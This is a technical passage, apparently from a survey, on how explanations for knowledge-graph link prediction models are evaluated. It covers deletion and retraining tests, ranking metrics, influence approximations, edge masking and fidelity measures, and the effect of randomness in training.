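A lower MRR means a more damaging deletion, so MRR ranks A first, then B, then C. B and C both move the predictions down two places in total, but the effect on MRR depends on where the drops occur. Falling from rank 2 to rank 3 lowers the reciprocal rank by 1/2 − 1/3 = 0.17, while falling from 3 to 4 lowers it by only 0.08. B causes the larger drop twice, for a total of 0.33, while C causes each drop once, for a total of 0.25. A moves one prediction down six places but lowers its reciprocal rank by only 0.38, barely more than B's total. Hits@2 ranks B first and A and C equally, and Hits@1 and Hits@10 don't change for any of the three.

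One remedy is to test only predictions that start at the same rank, as Rossi and colleagues did with rank 1. Hits@1 then shows exactly how many predictions lost first place. MRR is also easier to interpret, although a fall from rank 1 to rank 2 still lowers a prediction's reciprocal rank by 0.5, about as much as a fall from rank 2 to the bottom of the list.

Lonardi and colleagues also suggest the mean rank change, which gives every place equal weight, so one prediction falling 5,000 places can outweigh all the others. There is no agreed way to combine these measures. In *When Metrics Disagree*, Gul and Bhat (2026) found that MRR, Hits@k and mean rank often put link prediction models in conflicting orders. They weighted all the metrics equally because the field has no accepted weighting.

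### Fifty predictions, five methods

The disagreement also appears in real results, namely those of the 50-prediction replication by Lonardi and colleagues with ComplEx on FB15k-237. Besides the methods from the 2022 comparison, they tested the AnyBURL Explainer, which picks a fact by means of logical rules mined from the graph and never looks inside the model. Their full results were:

| Method | Mean number of facts | Mean rank change | MRR | Hits@1 |
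|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.821 | 72% |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.890 | 80% |
| Kelpie, single fact | 1 | 0.28 | 0.882 | 78% |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 0.927 | 86% |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.973 | 96% |

CRIAGE and the AnyBURL Explainer have almost the same mean rank change, but the individual rank changes differ, and with only 50 predictions one can work them out from the averages. CRIAGE's deletions overturned two predictions and lowered their ranks by seven places in total, which fits the MRR only if one fell to rank 2 and the other to rank 7. The AnyBURL Explainer's deletions overturned seven predictions, six of which fell to rank 2 and one to rank 3. By most people's standards the AnyBURL Explainer did much better, but the mean rank change barely reflects this.

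Single-fact Kelpie leads Data Poisoning by one prediction on Hits@1 but trails it by one place on mean rank change, so this evidence is too weak to call either method better.

Kelpie's 72% is also well above the 41% that remained in the 2022 experiment. The newer experiment used new training settings, a smaller batch of deletions and different predictions, and chance differences between trainings affected both experiments. The newer model was also less accurate, ranking the correct answer first for 23% of test facts, compared with 27% for the 2022 model.

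Explanation length is unlikely to have caused the 31-point gap, since Kelpie's explanations averaged 3.92 facts here and 3.83 in 2022. The choice of predictions probably isn't enough to account for it either, since the standard error of the difference is about 8 points for samples of 50 and 100.

Sun and colleagues also reran Kelpie with ComplEx on FB15k-237, using training parameters they describe as standard, and averaged five runs. Hits@1 fell by 58%, almost exactly the 2022 figure. This makes the new training settings a plausible cause. But they chose their 100 predictions by a different rule and ranked heads as well as tails, so their result doesn't isolate the cause.

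### Longer explanations have an advantage

Kelpie leads the table on every measure of effect, but it also deletes almost four times as many facts as the other methods. Deleting more of the evidence for a prediction usually weakens the prediction more. In the extreme case, a method could "explain" Mara's nationality with every fact about her. Deleting them all would probably ruin the prediction without showing which facts mattered.

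Sun and colleagues measured this advantage by changing only the number of facts that their method, eXpath, could delete. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, the MRR of the chosen predictions fell by 23% with one fact, 34% with two, 45% with four and 58% with eight. Explanation length can also change which method scores better. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, single-fact Kelpie lowered Hits@1 by 50% on average, compared with 56% for Data Poisoning. With up to four facts, Kelpie lowered it by 69%. Much of Kelpie's apparent superiority therefore comes from being able to use more facts. This ability is useful because some predictions do depend on several facts, but it is different from being better at finding the most important one.

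Rossi and colleagues tested whether Kelpie's explanations contained unnecessary facts. They dropped a random part of each explanation, deleted only the remaining facts and retrained the model. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, the effect on Hits@1 shrank by 39%. They take such reductions as proof that the explanations are mostly minimal, but this result seems to support a weaker conclusion. If an explanation is the smallest set of facts that overturns a prediction, no part of it can overturn the prediction alone, so the effect should shrink by 100%. After these partial deletions, about 36 of the 100 predictions still lost first place.

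Kelpie's stopping rule may be part of the reason. It accepts a set of facts only when the estimated drop in the prediction's rank is more than five places, although a drop of one is enough to lose first place. The stricter threshold makes success more likely after retraining, but it presumably also adds unnecessary facts to some explanations.

Dividing the effect by the number of facts would not make the comparison fair, because a fact's effect depends on which others go with it. f1 alone lowers Italy's score by 0.5, but f1 and f2 together lower it by 4.0. Dividing would make Data Poisoning, at 0.30 places per fact, look twice as good as Kelpie, at 0.15.

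Lonardi and colleagues propose a Pareto comparison that keeps length and effect separate. One explanation beats another only if it is at least as short and at least as effective, and strictly better on one of the two. In their example, deleting one fact moves a prediction from rank 1 to rank 16, and deleting a different pair of facts moves it to rank 31, so neither explanation beats the other. For Mara, f1 beats the chess fact f3 because each is a single fact, but f1 lowers the score by 0.5 and f3 lowers it by 0.1. The pair f1 and f2 neither beats f1 nor loses to it.

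In a Pareto comparison on the 50 predictions, with mean rank change as the effect, no method beats Kelpie or Data Poisoning. Data Poisoning beats the three other single-fact methods. With Hits@1 as the effect, the unbeaten methods are Kelpie and single-fact Kelpie. The comparison stops a method from winning through length alone, but it has the same faults as the measure of effect it uses. It also doesn't determine how much extra effect would justify a longer explanation. Someone checking thousands of predictions for errors might want one fact for each, while someone investigating a single drug might be happy to read four.

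## Estimating the change without full retraining

Retraining can test a proposed explanation, but it is too slow for finding one. If Mara had 20 facts and an explanation could contain up to four of them, there would be 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,195 possible explanations for a single prediction, and each would need its own training run to test. Rossi and colleagues set these limits for Kelpie, which considers only the 20 facts whose other entity is closest to the predicted tail in the graph.

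Explainers therefore search with a quick estimate of what retraining would do, and researchers retrain the model only for the final test. Lonardi and colleagues point out that explainers use quite different estimates. So two explainers may disagree about Mara simply because their estimates differ.

CRIAGE, Data Poisoning and Kelpie all save time by changing only one entity's vector and keeping the rest of the model fixed. They differ in how they compute the new vector.

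### CRIAGE's Taylor approximation

CRIAGE applies to models whose score is a product $z \cdot t$, where $t$ is the tail's vector and $z$ combines the vectors of the head and the relation. In DistMult, $z$ for (Mara, nationality, ?) is (2 × 1, 1 × 2) = (2, 2), and Italy's score is 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8.0. The candidate fact has the same tail as the prediction but its own head and relation, which combine into $z'$. Pezeshkpour and colleagues first work out what adding such a fact would do to $t$:

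1. Training has minimized a loss, so at the current $t$ the slope of the loss is zero. Otherwise, moving $t$ a little would have reduced the loss further.
2. The new fact adds a term $-\log p$ to the loss, where $p$ is the probability that the logistic function assigns to the fact's score. The slope of this term is $-(1-p)z'$, so the total slope at the current $t$ is no longer zero.
3. Retraining would move the tail's vector to a new position $\bar{t}$, where the slope is zero again. By a first-order Taylor approximation, the slope at $\bar{t}$ is the slope at $t$ plus the curvature times the distance moved. The curvature is $H_t + p(1-p)z'z'^\top$, where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss with respect to $t$.
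4. Setting the slope at $\bar{t}$ to zero and solving for the change gives

$$\bar{t} - t \approx (1-p)\left(H_t + p(1-p)\,z'z'^\top\right)^{-1} z'$$

Multiplying this change by $z$ gives the change in the prediction's score. For a deletion, CRIAGE uses the same formula with the sign flipped, so the estimated influence of a fact $f$ is

$$\Delta_f \approx (1-p)\; z^\top\left(H_t + p(1-p)\,z'z'^\top\right)^{-1} z'$$

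The factor $1-p$ in the formula is small when the model already fits the fact well, because such a fact has little further effect on the vector. The influence is also small when $H_t$ is large, which happens when the tail has many other facts that limit how far its vector moves. The influence is greatest when $z$ and $z'$ point in similar directions, so that moving Italy's vector towards one also moves it towards the other.

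In an invented example, the fact (Luca, nationality, Italy) has $z'$ = (1, 0) and a score of 3, so $p$ = 0.953. If the curvature $H_t$ is 0.5 in each coordinate, the formula gives an influence of 0.17, so deleting the fact would lower Italy's score from 8.0 to about 7.8.

Flipping the sign is slightly wrong for deletions. $H_t$ already includes the curvature of the deleted fact, so a Taylor approximation derived for deletion would subtract the term $p(1-p)z'z'^\top$ instead of adding it. In the example, subtracting it raises the influence from 0.17 to 0.21. The difference shrinks as the tail gains more facts.

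CRIAGE holds the vectors of the head and the relation fixed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues argue that the deleted fact affects these vectors only indirectly, and that including them would require third derivatives, which take too much computation. CRIAGE also fixes the vector of every competing candidate, so France's score cannot change and it estimates only the change in Italy's score.

The mathematics does not require CRIAGE's narrow choice of candidate facts. An appendix to the CRIAGE paper derives the same kind of formula for facts that share the prediction's head, but leaves testing it to future work.

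How well does the estimate match real retraining? In the leave-one-out test on Nations and Kinship, Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the order in which each method ranked the candidate facts with the true order. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The results for deletions, averaged over 10 targets, were:

| Estimate | Nations: Spearman | Nations: Kendall | Kinship: Spearman | Kinship: Kendall |
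|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Influence function | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Influence function without curvature | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.85 means that CRIAGE put more than 92% of the pairs of facts in the right order. The full influence function does a little better because it uses the curvature of all the model's parameters at once, and the last row shows how much the results depend on curvature. However, the full influence function ran out of memory on anything beyond very small graphs with 10-coordinate vectors.

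These correlations are excellent, but the test was easy. Nations has 1,592 training facts for 14 entities, or more than 100 per entity, compared with about 9 per entity in YAGO3-10. Deleting one fact from Nations is therefore a tiny change, and a first-order approximation works best for tiny changes. The correlations also measure only how well the estimates rank the facts, so estimates that were always half the true change would still have a correlation of 1. CRIAGE's poor results in later deletion tests don't contradict these correlations, since it considers only a narrow set of candidates.

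### Data Poisoning's gradient shift

Data Poisoning works with the head's vector, so it can cover every fact about Mara in the graph. Zhang and colleagues don't change relation vectors because they argue that each relation occurs in so many facts that a few deletions would barely affect its vector.

The method first finds the gradient of the prediction's score with respect to the head's vector $h$, that is, the direction in which the score rises fastest. It then shifts $h$ a short distance the opposite way:

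$$\tilde{h} = h - \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial \phi(h, r, t)}{\partial h}$$

Next, it scores each of the head's known facts $(h, r_i, t_i)$ with the old vector and with the shifted one, and picks the fact with the highest value of

$$\eta_i = \phi(h, r_i, t_i) - \lambda\,\phi(\tilde{h}, r_i, t_i)$$

where the user chooses the step size $\varepsilon$ and the weight $\lambda$. The reasoning is that a fact whose score suffers together with the prediction's score was probably pulling the head's vector in the prediction's favour during training.

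In DistMult, the gradient is the product of the relation and tail vectors, which is (3, 2) for "nationality" and Italy. With a step size of 0.1, Mara's vector moves from (2, 1) to (1.7, 0.8), and Italy's score falls from 8.0 to 6.7. The table shows the second step with $\lambda$ = 1 and invented vectors for the other relations and tails.

| Fact | Relation vector × tail vector | Score before the shift | Score after the shift | $\eta$ |
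|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (born in Turin) | (2, 1) | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| f2 (sits in parliament) | (1, 2) | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| f3 (plays chess) | (−1, 3) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Data Poisoning would choose f1. It uses the value 0.8 only to rank the facts, not to estimate how far Italy's score would fall without f1.

There are two reasons to doubt that order. First, with $\lambda$ = 1, $\eta$ in DistMult is the step size times the product of two gradients, (3, 2) for the prediction and (2, 1) for f1, so it closely resembles the influence function without curvature, which did very badly on Nations. Second, Zhang and colleagues argue that the more plausible a fact is, the more it contributes to the head's final vector. CRIAGE's factor $1-p$ implies the opposite, and when Pezeshkpour and colleagues ordered facts by score alone, the correlation with the true order on Nations was −0.01. Still, Data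 Poisoning does well in deletion tests, so its ordering must often be good enough to find an important fact.

Rossi and colleagues report that the method works less well on ConvE, and attribute this to the shape of the scoring function. In ComplEx, the gradient with respect to the head's vector doesn't depend on that vector, and in TransE it is effectively constant over a small shift, so one step in the direction of the gradient is reliable. ConvE passes the head through several layers, so the gradient can change over the course of the step, and a step of arbitrary length may not have the intended effect.

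Their own results only partly support this. On ConvE, deleting the facts chosen by Data Poisoning lowered Hits@1 at least as much as deleting those chosen by single-fact Kelpie on four of five datasets. Data Poisoning's weakness appears when the task is to add facts to other entities so that the model makes the same prediction for them. On YAGO3-10, its added facts raised Hits@1 by 0.37 on ConvE, compared with 0.81 for single-fact Kelpie, while the two methods were nearly equal on ComplEx.

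The basic method cannot select (Turin, located in, Italy), because that fact doesn't include Mara. Zhang and colleagues have a separate procedure for such facts. It starts with the desired shift in Mara's vector, works out which shift in Turin's vector would move Mara's vector in that direction, and then scores the facts about Turin. They designed it as a stealthier attack, since someone checking the data would probably look only at facts about Mara and Italy. It could also find explanations further away in the graph, although each extra step adds another approximation.

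### Kelpie's copies of one entity

Kelpie replaces the formula with a small training run, which Rossi and colleagues call post-training. To estimate the effect of deleting f1 and f2 together, it does the following:

1. It adds a copy of Mara to the trained model as a new entity with a random vector, and trains that vector on all of Mara's facts. Every other vector and parameter stays frozen.
2. It adds a second copy and trains its vector on all of Mara's facts except f1 and f2.
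3. It ranks Italy as the nationality of each copy.
4. It subtracts the first copy's rank from the second's.

Suppose the first copy ends up at (1.9, 1.1), which gives Italy a score of 7.9 and France 6.3. The second ends up at (0.5, 1.25), which gives Italy 4.0 and France 5.5. Italy therefore falls from rank 1 to rank 2, an estimated drop of one place.

Post-training itself can shift a vector slightly, for instance when an entity has very few facts or when the original training stopped before its vector had settled. Comparing the second copy with the first, rather than with the original Mara, cancels out much of this shift because both copies come from post-training.

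On FB15k-237, training a copy requires learning one vector from one entity's facts, whereas full retraining requires learning 14,778 entity and relation vectors from 272,115 facts. Kelpie also tests only some of the 6,195 combinations. It tests each fact alone, then tries larger sets in order of their members' average effect, and moves on when the results decline. It usually needs a few dozen to a few hundred post-trainings per prediction.

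Post-training has three advantages over the two formulas: it works with any scoring function, it measures the joint effect of several facts, and it allows France's score to change along with Italy's. However, everything except Mara's vector still reflects the deleted facts. The original training used f1 to adjust Turin's vector as well as Mara's, and post-training leaves Turin's vector unchanged. This hardly matters for Turin, which presumably appears in many facts. But if Mara were the only member of the Italian parliament in the graph, f2 might have largely determined the parliament's vector, and full retraining could change it a lot.

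Rossi and colleagues say that an entity's vector depends partly on neighbouring vectors and on shared parameters, which are numbers the model uses for every triple, such as ConvE's filters. Deleting a few triples probably changes the shared parameters little, but post-training cannot be used to check this.

A compromise is to retrain the vectors of neighbouring entities too. *KGExplainer* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks for explanations by removing one entity at a time, along with its facts, from the part of the graph that surrounds the prediction. It then retrains the entity vectors in that area, keeping all relation vectors and the vectors of a surrounding ring of entities fixed so that the new vectors remain comparable with the old. Because retraining starts from the old vectors, traces of the removed facts may remain if the retraining is short. In the paper's timings on FB15k-237,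 an explanation took 15 seconds with CRIAGE, 17 with KGExplainer and 29 with Kelpie.

### Hiding edges from a graph neural network

A different shortcut is possible when the model takes the graph as input at prediction time. A graph neural network updates the entities' vectors in layers, and in each layer an entity receives messages from its neighbours along the edges. After two layers, Mara's vector depends on Turin and, through (Turin, located in, Italy), on Italy. A scoring function such as DistMult then scores the triple from the final vectors. To see what the prediction would be without f1, one can remove that edge from the input and rerun the network with its weights unchanged.

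*Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Chang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces Power-Link, which explains a prediction with paths from its head to its tail. A three-layer network receives messages from at most three steps away, so only edges within that distance can affect its prediction. Power-Link learns a mask that gives each of these edges a weight between 0 and 1, then extracts paths that run through the most heavily weighted edges.

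Chang and colleagues evaluate the mask with two fidelity measures. Let $G_c$ be the neighbourhood, $G_s$ the part that the mask keeps, and $G_{c \setminus s}$ the part that is left over. If $y_i(G)$ is the network's score for the $i$-th of $N$ predictions when it reads the graph $G$, then

$$\text{Fidelity}{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,y_i(G_c) - y_i(G_{c \setminus s})\,\right|$$

$$\text{Fidelity}{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,y_i(G_s) - y_i(G_c)\,\right|$$

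Fidelity+ is the absolute change in the score when the explanation is removed from the network's input, so it should be high. Fidelity− is the absolute change when the explanation is the only input, so it should be low. For instance, suppose a network gives Mara's Italian nationality a score of 0.90, which drops to 0.30 without f1 and f2 and to 0.85 with only f1 and f2. Fidelity+ is then 0.60 and Fidelity− is 0.05. Because it uses the absolute change, Fidelity+ can also be high when removing the explanation raises the score, which seems like a mistake for a measure of supporting evidence.

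A third measure concerns the paths. Chang and colleagues delete the edges on the best path outright and count how often the prediction's rank falls. They compared Power-Link with a version of GNNExplainer, an older masking method, that they had adapted to produce paths. On 500 predictions from FB15k-237, by a network with TransE as its scoring function, the results were:

| Method | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Predictions whose rank fell |
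|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Link | 0.699 | 0.088 | 37 of 500 |
| GNNExplainer, adapted | 0.479 | 0.418 | 32 of 500 |

Power-Link scores far better on the fidelity measures, but deleting its best path lowered the rank of only five more predictions. The fidelity measures evaluate the whole mask, which can spread weight over thousands of edges, while a user sees only a path of at most a few edges. High fidelity for the mask is therefore weak evidence about the quality of that path as an explanation. The gap varies between networks. With another network, which used DistMult for scoring, deleting Power-Link's best path lowered the rank of 63% of the predictions.

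### What masking and retraining each measure

Masking an edge shows how much the trained model uses it for a prediction, while retraining without the edge shows how it affected what the model learned. Embedding models such as ComplEx don't take edges as input when making predictions, so masking isn't possible and retraining is the only option.

For a graph neural network, masking facts and retraining without them can give different results. The network may have learned from thousands of other politicians that a birthplace is good evidence of nationality. Masking those facts doesn't change the prediction because they lie outside Mara's neighbourhood, but a network trained without them might never have learned the pattern. Conversely, masking f1 may ruin the prediction because the trained network relies heavily on birthplaces. If researchers deleted birthplaces throughout the graph and retrained,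 the new network might learn to rely on parliamentary seats instead and still predict Italy.

Masking and retraining will often give similar answers when only a few facts are removed. Removing one fact out of 272,115 hardly affects weights shared across the whole graph, and f1 is missing from the input either way. The main exception is a network that also learns a starting vector for each entity, because retraining would change Mara's starting vector and masking would not.

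Masking fits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness better than retraining does, because it intervenes in the process by which the model reaches its answer. Masking is in principle the better way to find out why the deployed network predicts Italy, but retraining is better for finding out which records to correct before the next training run.

### The out-of-distribution objection

Masking edges can give the network a graph unlike any it was trained on. The model may behave erratically on such out-of-distribution input, so a change in the score might reflect how unfamiliar the graph is rather than how important the hidden edges are.

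Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate this with MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The accepted explanation for many of the positive cases is a nitro group, which has only two edges. Computing Fidelity− requires feeding the network those two edges alone. The network learned from whole molecules, so there is no reason to trust its output on such a fragment, and the correct explanation can score badly. *GInX-Eval* (2023) found signs of this on the same data. The network's internal representations of explanations extracted from toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules.

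Hiding facts can give a model inputs unlike its training data, but knowledge graphs partly avoid this problem because the number of facts per entity varies greatly. If Mara has 20 facts and the test hides two of them, she looks like any other entity with 18 facts. The problem is much greater for Fidelity−, which keeps only the explanation. For one network on FB15k-237, the average neighbourhood in Chang and colleagues' experiments had 51,649 edges, so this removes almost all of them. Fractional masks also create unfamiliar inputs, since no training graph contained a birthplace with a weight of 0.4.

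The Power-Link experiments seem to include an example of this. Chang and colleagues also tested PGExplainer, another masking method. For one network on FB15k-237, it had a Fidelity+ of 0.835, which on its own would suggest excellent explanations, but its Fidelity− was 0.836. The score therefore changed by almost the same large amount whether the network was given only the explanation or everything except the explanation. If the mask had separated important edges from unimportant ones, one of these changes should have been much smaller. More likely, this network predicts poorly on any heavily masked graph.

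One reply is to retrain the model. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test for image models called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the supposedly important pixels from both the training and test images and trains a new model, so that images with missing pixels are normal for that model. The deletion test for link prediction follows the same logic, which is a point in its favour, because a model retrained without f1 and f2 learns only from a graph that lacks them.

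Retraining answers the objection, but it produces a new model that may reach its predictions differently from the one the user wanted explained. Zheng and colleagues rule out retraining on more practical grounds, because an evaluator often has access only to a finished model and can't train it again. They also want a measure that gives the same result each time.

They respond by repairing the fidelity measures. They first define a good explanation as a small subgraph such that, once its presence is known, the rest of the graph provides almost no further information about the model's output. They show that the usual fidelity measures often fail to rank explanations by this standard when masking shifts the distribution. They then introduce a family of modified measures and prove that these are robust to the shift in a wide range of cases. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the modified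 measures agreed better with comparisons against known explanations than the usual ones did.

This is probably the best available answer for someone who can't retrain. But the theory covers node and graph classification, so it would still need testing on link prediction, where the output is a ranking of thousands of entities. Lonardi and colleagues' 2025 comparison doesn't provide that test, because it evaluates explanations of ComplEx by actual retraining and doesn't include masking.

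### Distilled evaluators

Embedding models don't take edges as input, but one can train a second model that does. Ma and colleagues do this in KGExplainer to test whether an explanation is enough to support a prediction, because an embedding model can't score a triple from the explanation alone. They use distillation, training a graph neural network to reproduce the embedding model's scores from the part of the graph around each triple. The training loss is the squared difference between the two models' scores, plus a term that pushes the scores of known triples above those of corrupted ones.

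The trained network evaluates each explanation using only that explanation as input. Recall@1 is the share of the originally top-ranked predictions that the network still ranks first.

The estimate is reliable only if the evaluator resembles the original model. To show that it does, Ma and colleagues report that the two are about equally accurate. On FB15k-237, RotatE (an embedding model that treats relations as rotations) has a Hits@1 of 42.1% and its evaluator 39.3%. But two models can be equally accurate while getting different predictions right, or the same ones for different reasons. And for DistMult on WN18, the evaluator's Hits@1 was 16.7%, compared with 9.5% for the original, so the evaluator evidently behaves differently from the model it is meant to copy.

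The out-of-distribution objection also applies here. The evaluator learned from connected pieces of the graph, so it may handle connected explanations better than the scattered facts that CRIAGE and Kelpie supply. As a control, Ma and colleagues joined the head and tail by randomly chosen paths. On WN18, these random explanations reached a Recall@1 of 86.1%, compared with 86.7% for CRIAGE, 88.3% for Kelpie and 98.8% for KGExplainer with RotatE. An explainer that picks paths at random therefore scores nearly as well as CRIAGE and Kelpie on this graph. On FB15k-237, the control reached only 50.4%, well below every real method, so the measure is more informative there.

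Lonardi and colleagues raise a further problem, which they call data contamination. KGExplainer uses vectors trained on the whole graph and keeps many of them frozen. An explanation may therefore appear to support a prediction by itself when part of the support comes from facts already encoded in the frozen vectors.

### Circularity

Kelpie searches for the facts whose removal it estimates will lower a prediction's plausibility the most, and researchers then judge it by how much the plausibility drops. This kind of test is partly circular for Kelpie, CRIAGE and Data Poisoning. But they search with an estimate and the test uses real retraining, so they can still fail, as CRIAGE regularly does.

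For these methods, the test measures the quality of the estimate. An explainer that fully retrained the model for every possible set of facts would get the best possible result by definition, however little people learned about the model from its explanations. A table of drops in plausibility shows how close each method comes to that exhaustive search. It doesn't support the assumption that the facts with the largest drop are the right explanation, because every method in the table shares that assumption.

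The charge is more serious for masking. Power-Link trains its mask with a loss that rewards a high score when the network is given only the masked graph. For predictions that already score highly, this is nearly the same as rewarding a low Fidelity−, and the same network is used to compute both the loss and Fidelity−, without retraining. A low Fidelity− therefore mostly shows that the optimization worked. GNNExplainer uses the same loss and got a Fidelity− of 0.418 where Power-Link got 0.088, so the comparison shows that Power-Link optimizes better in that case. Deleting the paths is a more independent test, and on that test Power-Link led by five predictions in 500.

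Searching also inflates the estimates. Suppose that none of 20 facts has any effect, and that each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The largest of the 20 estimates will still average about 1.9 points, so an explainer that picks the largest will report an effect where none exists. Larger searches make this worse, and Kelpie may compare hundreds of sets. The estimated drop for the chosen explanation is therefore no evidence that the explanation works. That evidence has to come from a fresh retraining that played no part in the choice.

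## Separating the effect of deletion from the randomness of training

Even retraining the model from scratch doesn't show whether deleting f1 and f2 lowered Italy's rank, because Italy's score would also change if the model were retrained on exactly the same facts. Training uses random numbers, so each run produces different vectors. When Italy drops to rank 2 after the deletion, the cause may be the deletion or the randomness of the new run. To distinguish the two, we need to know how often predictions fail after retraining when no relevant facts have been deleted.

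### Why a fixed seed does not help

Chance enters training in five places:

- The vectors start from random values.
- Training shuffles the triples before each pass through the data and processes them in small batches.
- The corrupted triples contain randomly chosen entities, a step known as negative sampling.
- Many models use dropout, which switches off a random part of the model at each step so that it doesn't rely too much on any one coordinate.
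- Different graphics processors (GPUs) can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

A program's random numbers all follow from a starting number called the seed. Training again with the same seed, data and machine usually produces the same model. But fixing the seed doesn't isolate the effect of a deletion, because the deletion also changes how the program uses the random numbers. Suppose the generator picks Osaka, Lima and Oslo to corrupt the first three triples. If someone deletes the first triple, the second gets Osaka, the third gets Lima, and every later triple also gets a different entity. The shuffled order changes too. Only the initial vectors stay the same, provided that every entity still has at least one fact.

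A programmer could tie the random numbers to individual triples, so that the triples left after a deletion keep the same corrupted copies. This would probably help little. Méroué and colleagues trained models with identical seeds and data on five types of GPU, and the results differed about as much as those of models trained with different seeds. If rounding differences can change the results this much, removing a fact can too.

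### How much two runs disagree

The GPU experiment is part of *Link Prediction or Perdition*, in which Méroué and colleagues trained seven models with five seeds each: TransE, RotatE, DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE, the graph neural network RGCN and a Transformer. They used three graphs, FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-S (an extract from Wikidata with 2,034 entities). RGCN needed too much memory for FB15k-237, which left 20 combinations of model and graph.

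Overall accuracy hardly varied across seeds. The standard deviation of the MRR was 0.006 or less in 17 of the 20 combinations. Individual predictions varied far more. For most combinations, the top-1 overlap (the share of test queries for which two runs rank the same entity first) was close to or below 0.6.

The top-ten lists differed too. On FB15k-237, two RotatE runs shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten entities. For nearly a quarter of the queries, no entity appeared in the top ten of all five RotatE runs, and all five runs had the same ten entities for only 54 of 40,932 queries. TransE was much more stable, with a top-1 overlap between 0.8 and 1 and nearly eight shared entities in the top ten. However, a stable model is not necessarily accurate, since TransE had the lowest MRR of the seven models on WN18RR.

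Méroué and colleagues also varied the initial vectors, the order of the triples, negative sampling and dropout one at a time. Each alone caused about as much disagreement as all of them together. Careful tuning didn't reliably reduce it. The worst settings gave unstable predictions, but the best were not consistently more stable than the middling ones.

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024) looked only at the correct answer in an earlier study, *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*. Predictive multiplicity means that models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same query. For each of six models on four graphs, they tuned a baseline, retrained it with new seeds and kept ten runs whose Hits@k was at most 0.01 below the baseline's. A query counted as conflicting if any of these runs differed from the baseline on whether the correct answer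 was in the top k. Between 8% and 39% of test queries were conflicting, depending on the model and graph. This share rises with the number of runs, so two runs alone would conflict on fewer queries.

Both groups tried to reduce the disagreement by voting. In one version, each run gives points to the candidates according to their position, and the totals decide the final ranking. When Zhu and colleagues combined ten runs, the best voting methods removed 66% to 78% of the conflicts. Méroué and colleagues combined five runs and compared whole top-ten lists. The overlap increased for every model, but much of the disagreement remained. Voting would also make a deletion test require a lot of computation, because with ten runs per vote, the model must be trained ten times before the deletion and ten times after it.

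These figures don't show how much random loss to expect among correct predictions in a deletion test, because the top-1 overlap covers all test queries, and on FB15k-237 the models get about three quarters of them wrong. If two runs agree on 90% of the queries that the first run got right and on 50% of the others, the overlap is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if the runs agreed on 60% of both groups. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a random loss of either 10% or 40% among correct predictions. A loss nearer 10% seems more likely, since Méroué and colleagues found that runs mostly agreed on whether the correct answer was in the top ten.

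### Predictions at rank 1 can only stay or fall

Kelpie's protocol and its successors test only predictions that the original model ranked first. Some of these ranked first only because of chance in training, and may lose that rank when the model is retrained, even if nothing is deleted.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 queries. It gets 200 right in every run, gets another 100 right in half of the runs, and never gets the rest right, so a typical run gets 250 right. If someone retrains the model on the same data, it gets the same 200 right again but misses 25 of the other 50. So 10% of the previously correct predictions fail without any deletion. Hits@1 over all 1,000 queries is still 0.25, because the model now gets 25 other queries right. A deletion test doesn't count these gains, because it only covers predictions that started at rank 1.

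This selection effect explains how accuracy can stay constant while correct predictions disappear. It may also explain why random deletions barely changed the MRR in Zhang and colleagues' poisoning experiments. Their targets were random test facts of any rank, so some could rise in rank while others fell.

Data from a later study by the same group, *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, give an upper limit on the effect. Méroué and colleagues trained DistMult 20 times on FB15k-237. An average run ranked the correct answer first for 25% of the queries, and at least one of the 20 runs did so for 36%. The random loss would be largest if the successes were spread evenly over that 36%. Each of these queries would then succeed in about 14 runs and fail in 6, so a prediction that was correct in one run would fail in about 32% of the others (6 of 19). The same calculation for WN18RR, where the figures are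 44% and 48%, gives 9%. These limits are inferred from the published averages, and the true losses are lower if some of these queries succeed in more runs than others. ComplEx had the same two averages as DistMult on FB15k-237, so its limit there is also 32%.

Accuracy sets a limit as well. If a retrained model is as accurate as the original, every correct prediction it loses must be balanced by one that it gains, and it can gain only where the original was wrong. Zhu and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that the share of queries on which two such models conflict is at most

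$$2(1 - H) + \varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the baseline's Hits@k and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted difference in accuracy. In Rossi and colleagues' experiments, ComplEx had a Hits@1 of 0.83 on the older FB15k. An equally accurate retraining could therefore lose at most 0.17 / 0.83, or about 21%, of the correct predictions. On FB15k-237, where Hits@1 was 0.27, this argument gives no useful limit.

### Losses after random changes to the data

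The most direct evidence comes from Bhardwaj and colleagues' attack experiments, where random deletions alone accounted for most of ComplEx's losses on FB15k-237. The table gives Hits@1 on that graph for all four of their models after one change to the training data per target. Hits@1 was 1.00 before the changes. A neighbouring fact is one that shares an entity with the target.

| Change for each target | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
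|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random fact anywhere | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Delete a random fact anywhere | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Delete a random neighbouring fact | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Delete the neighbouring fact chosen by the best method | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

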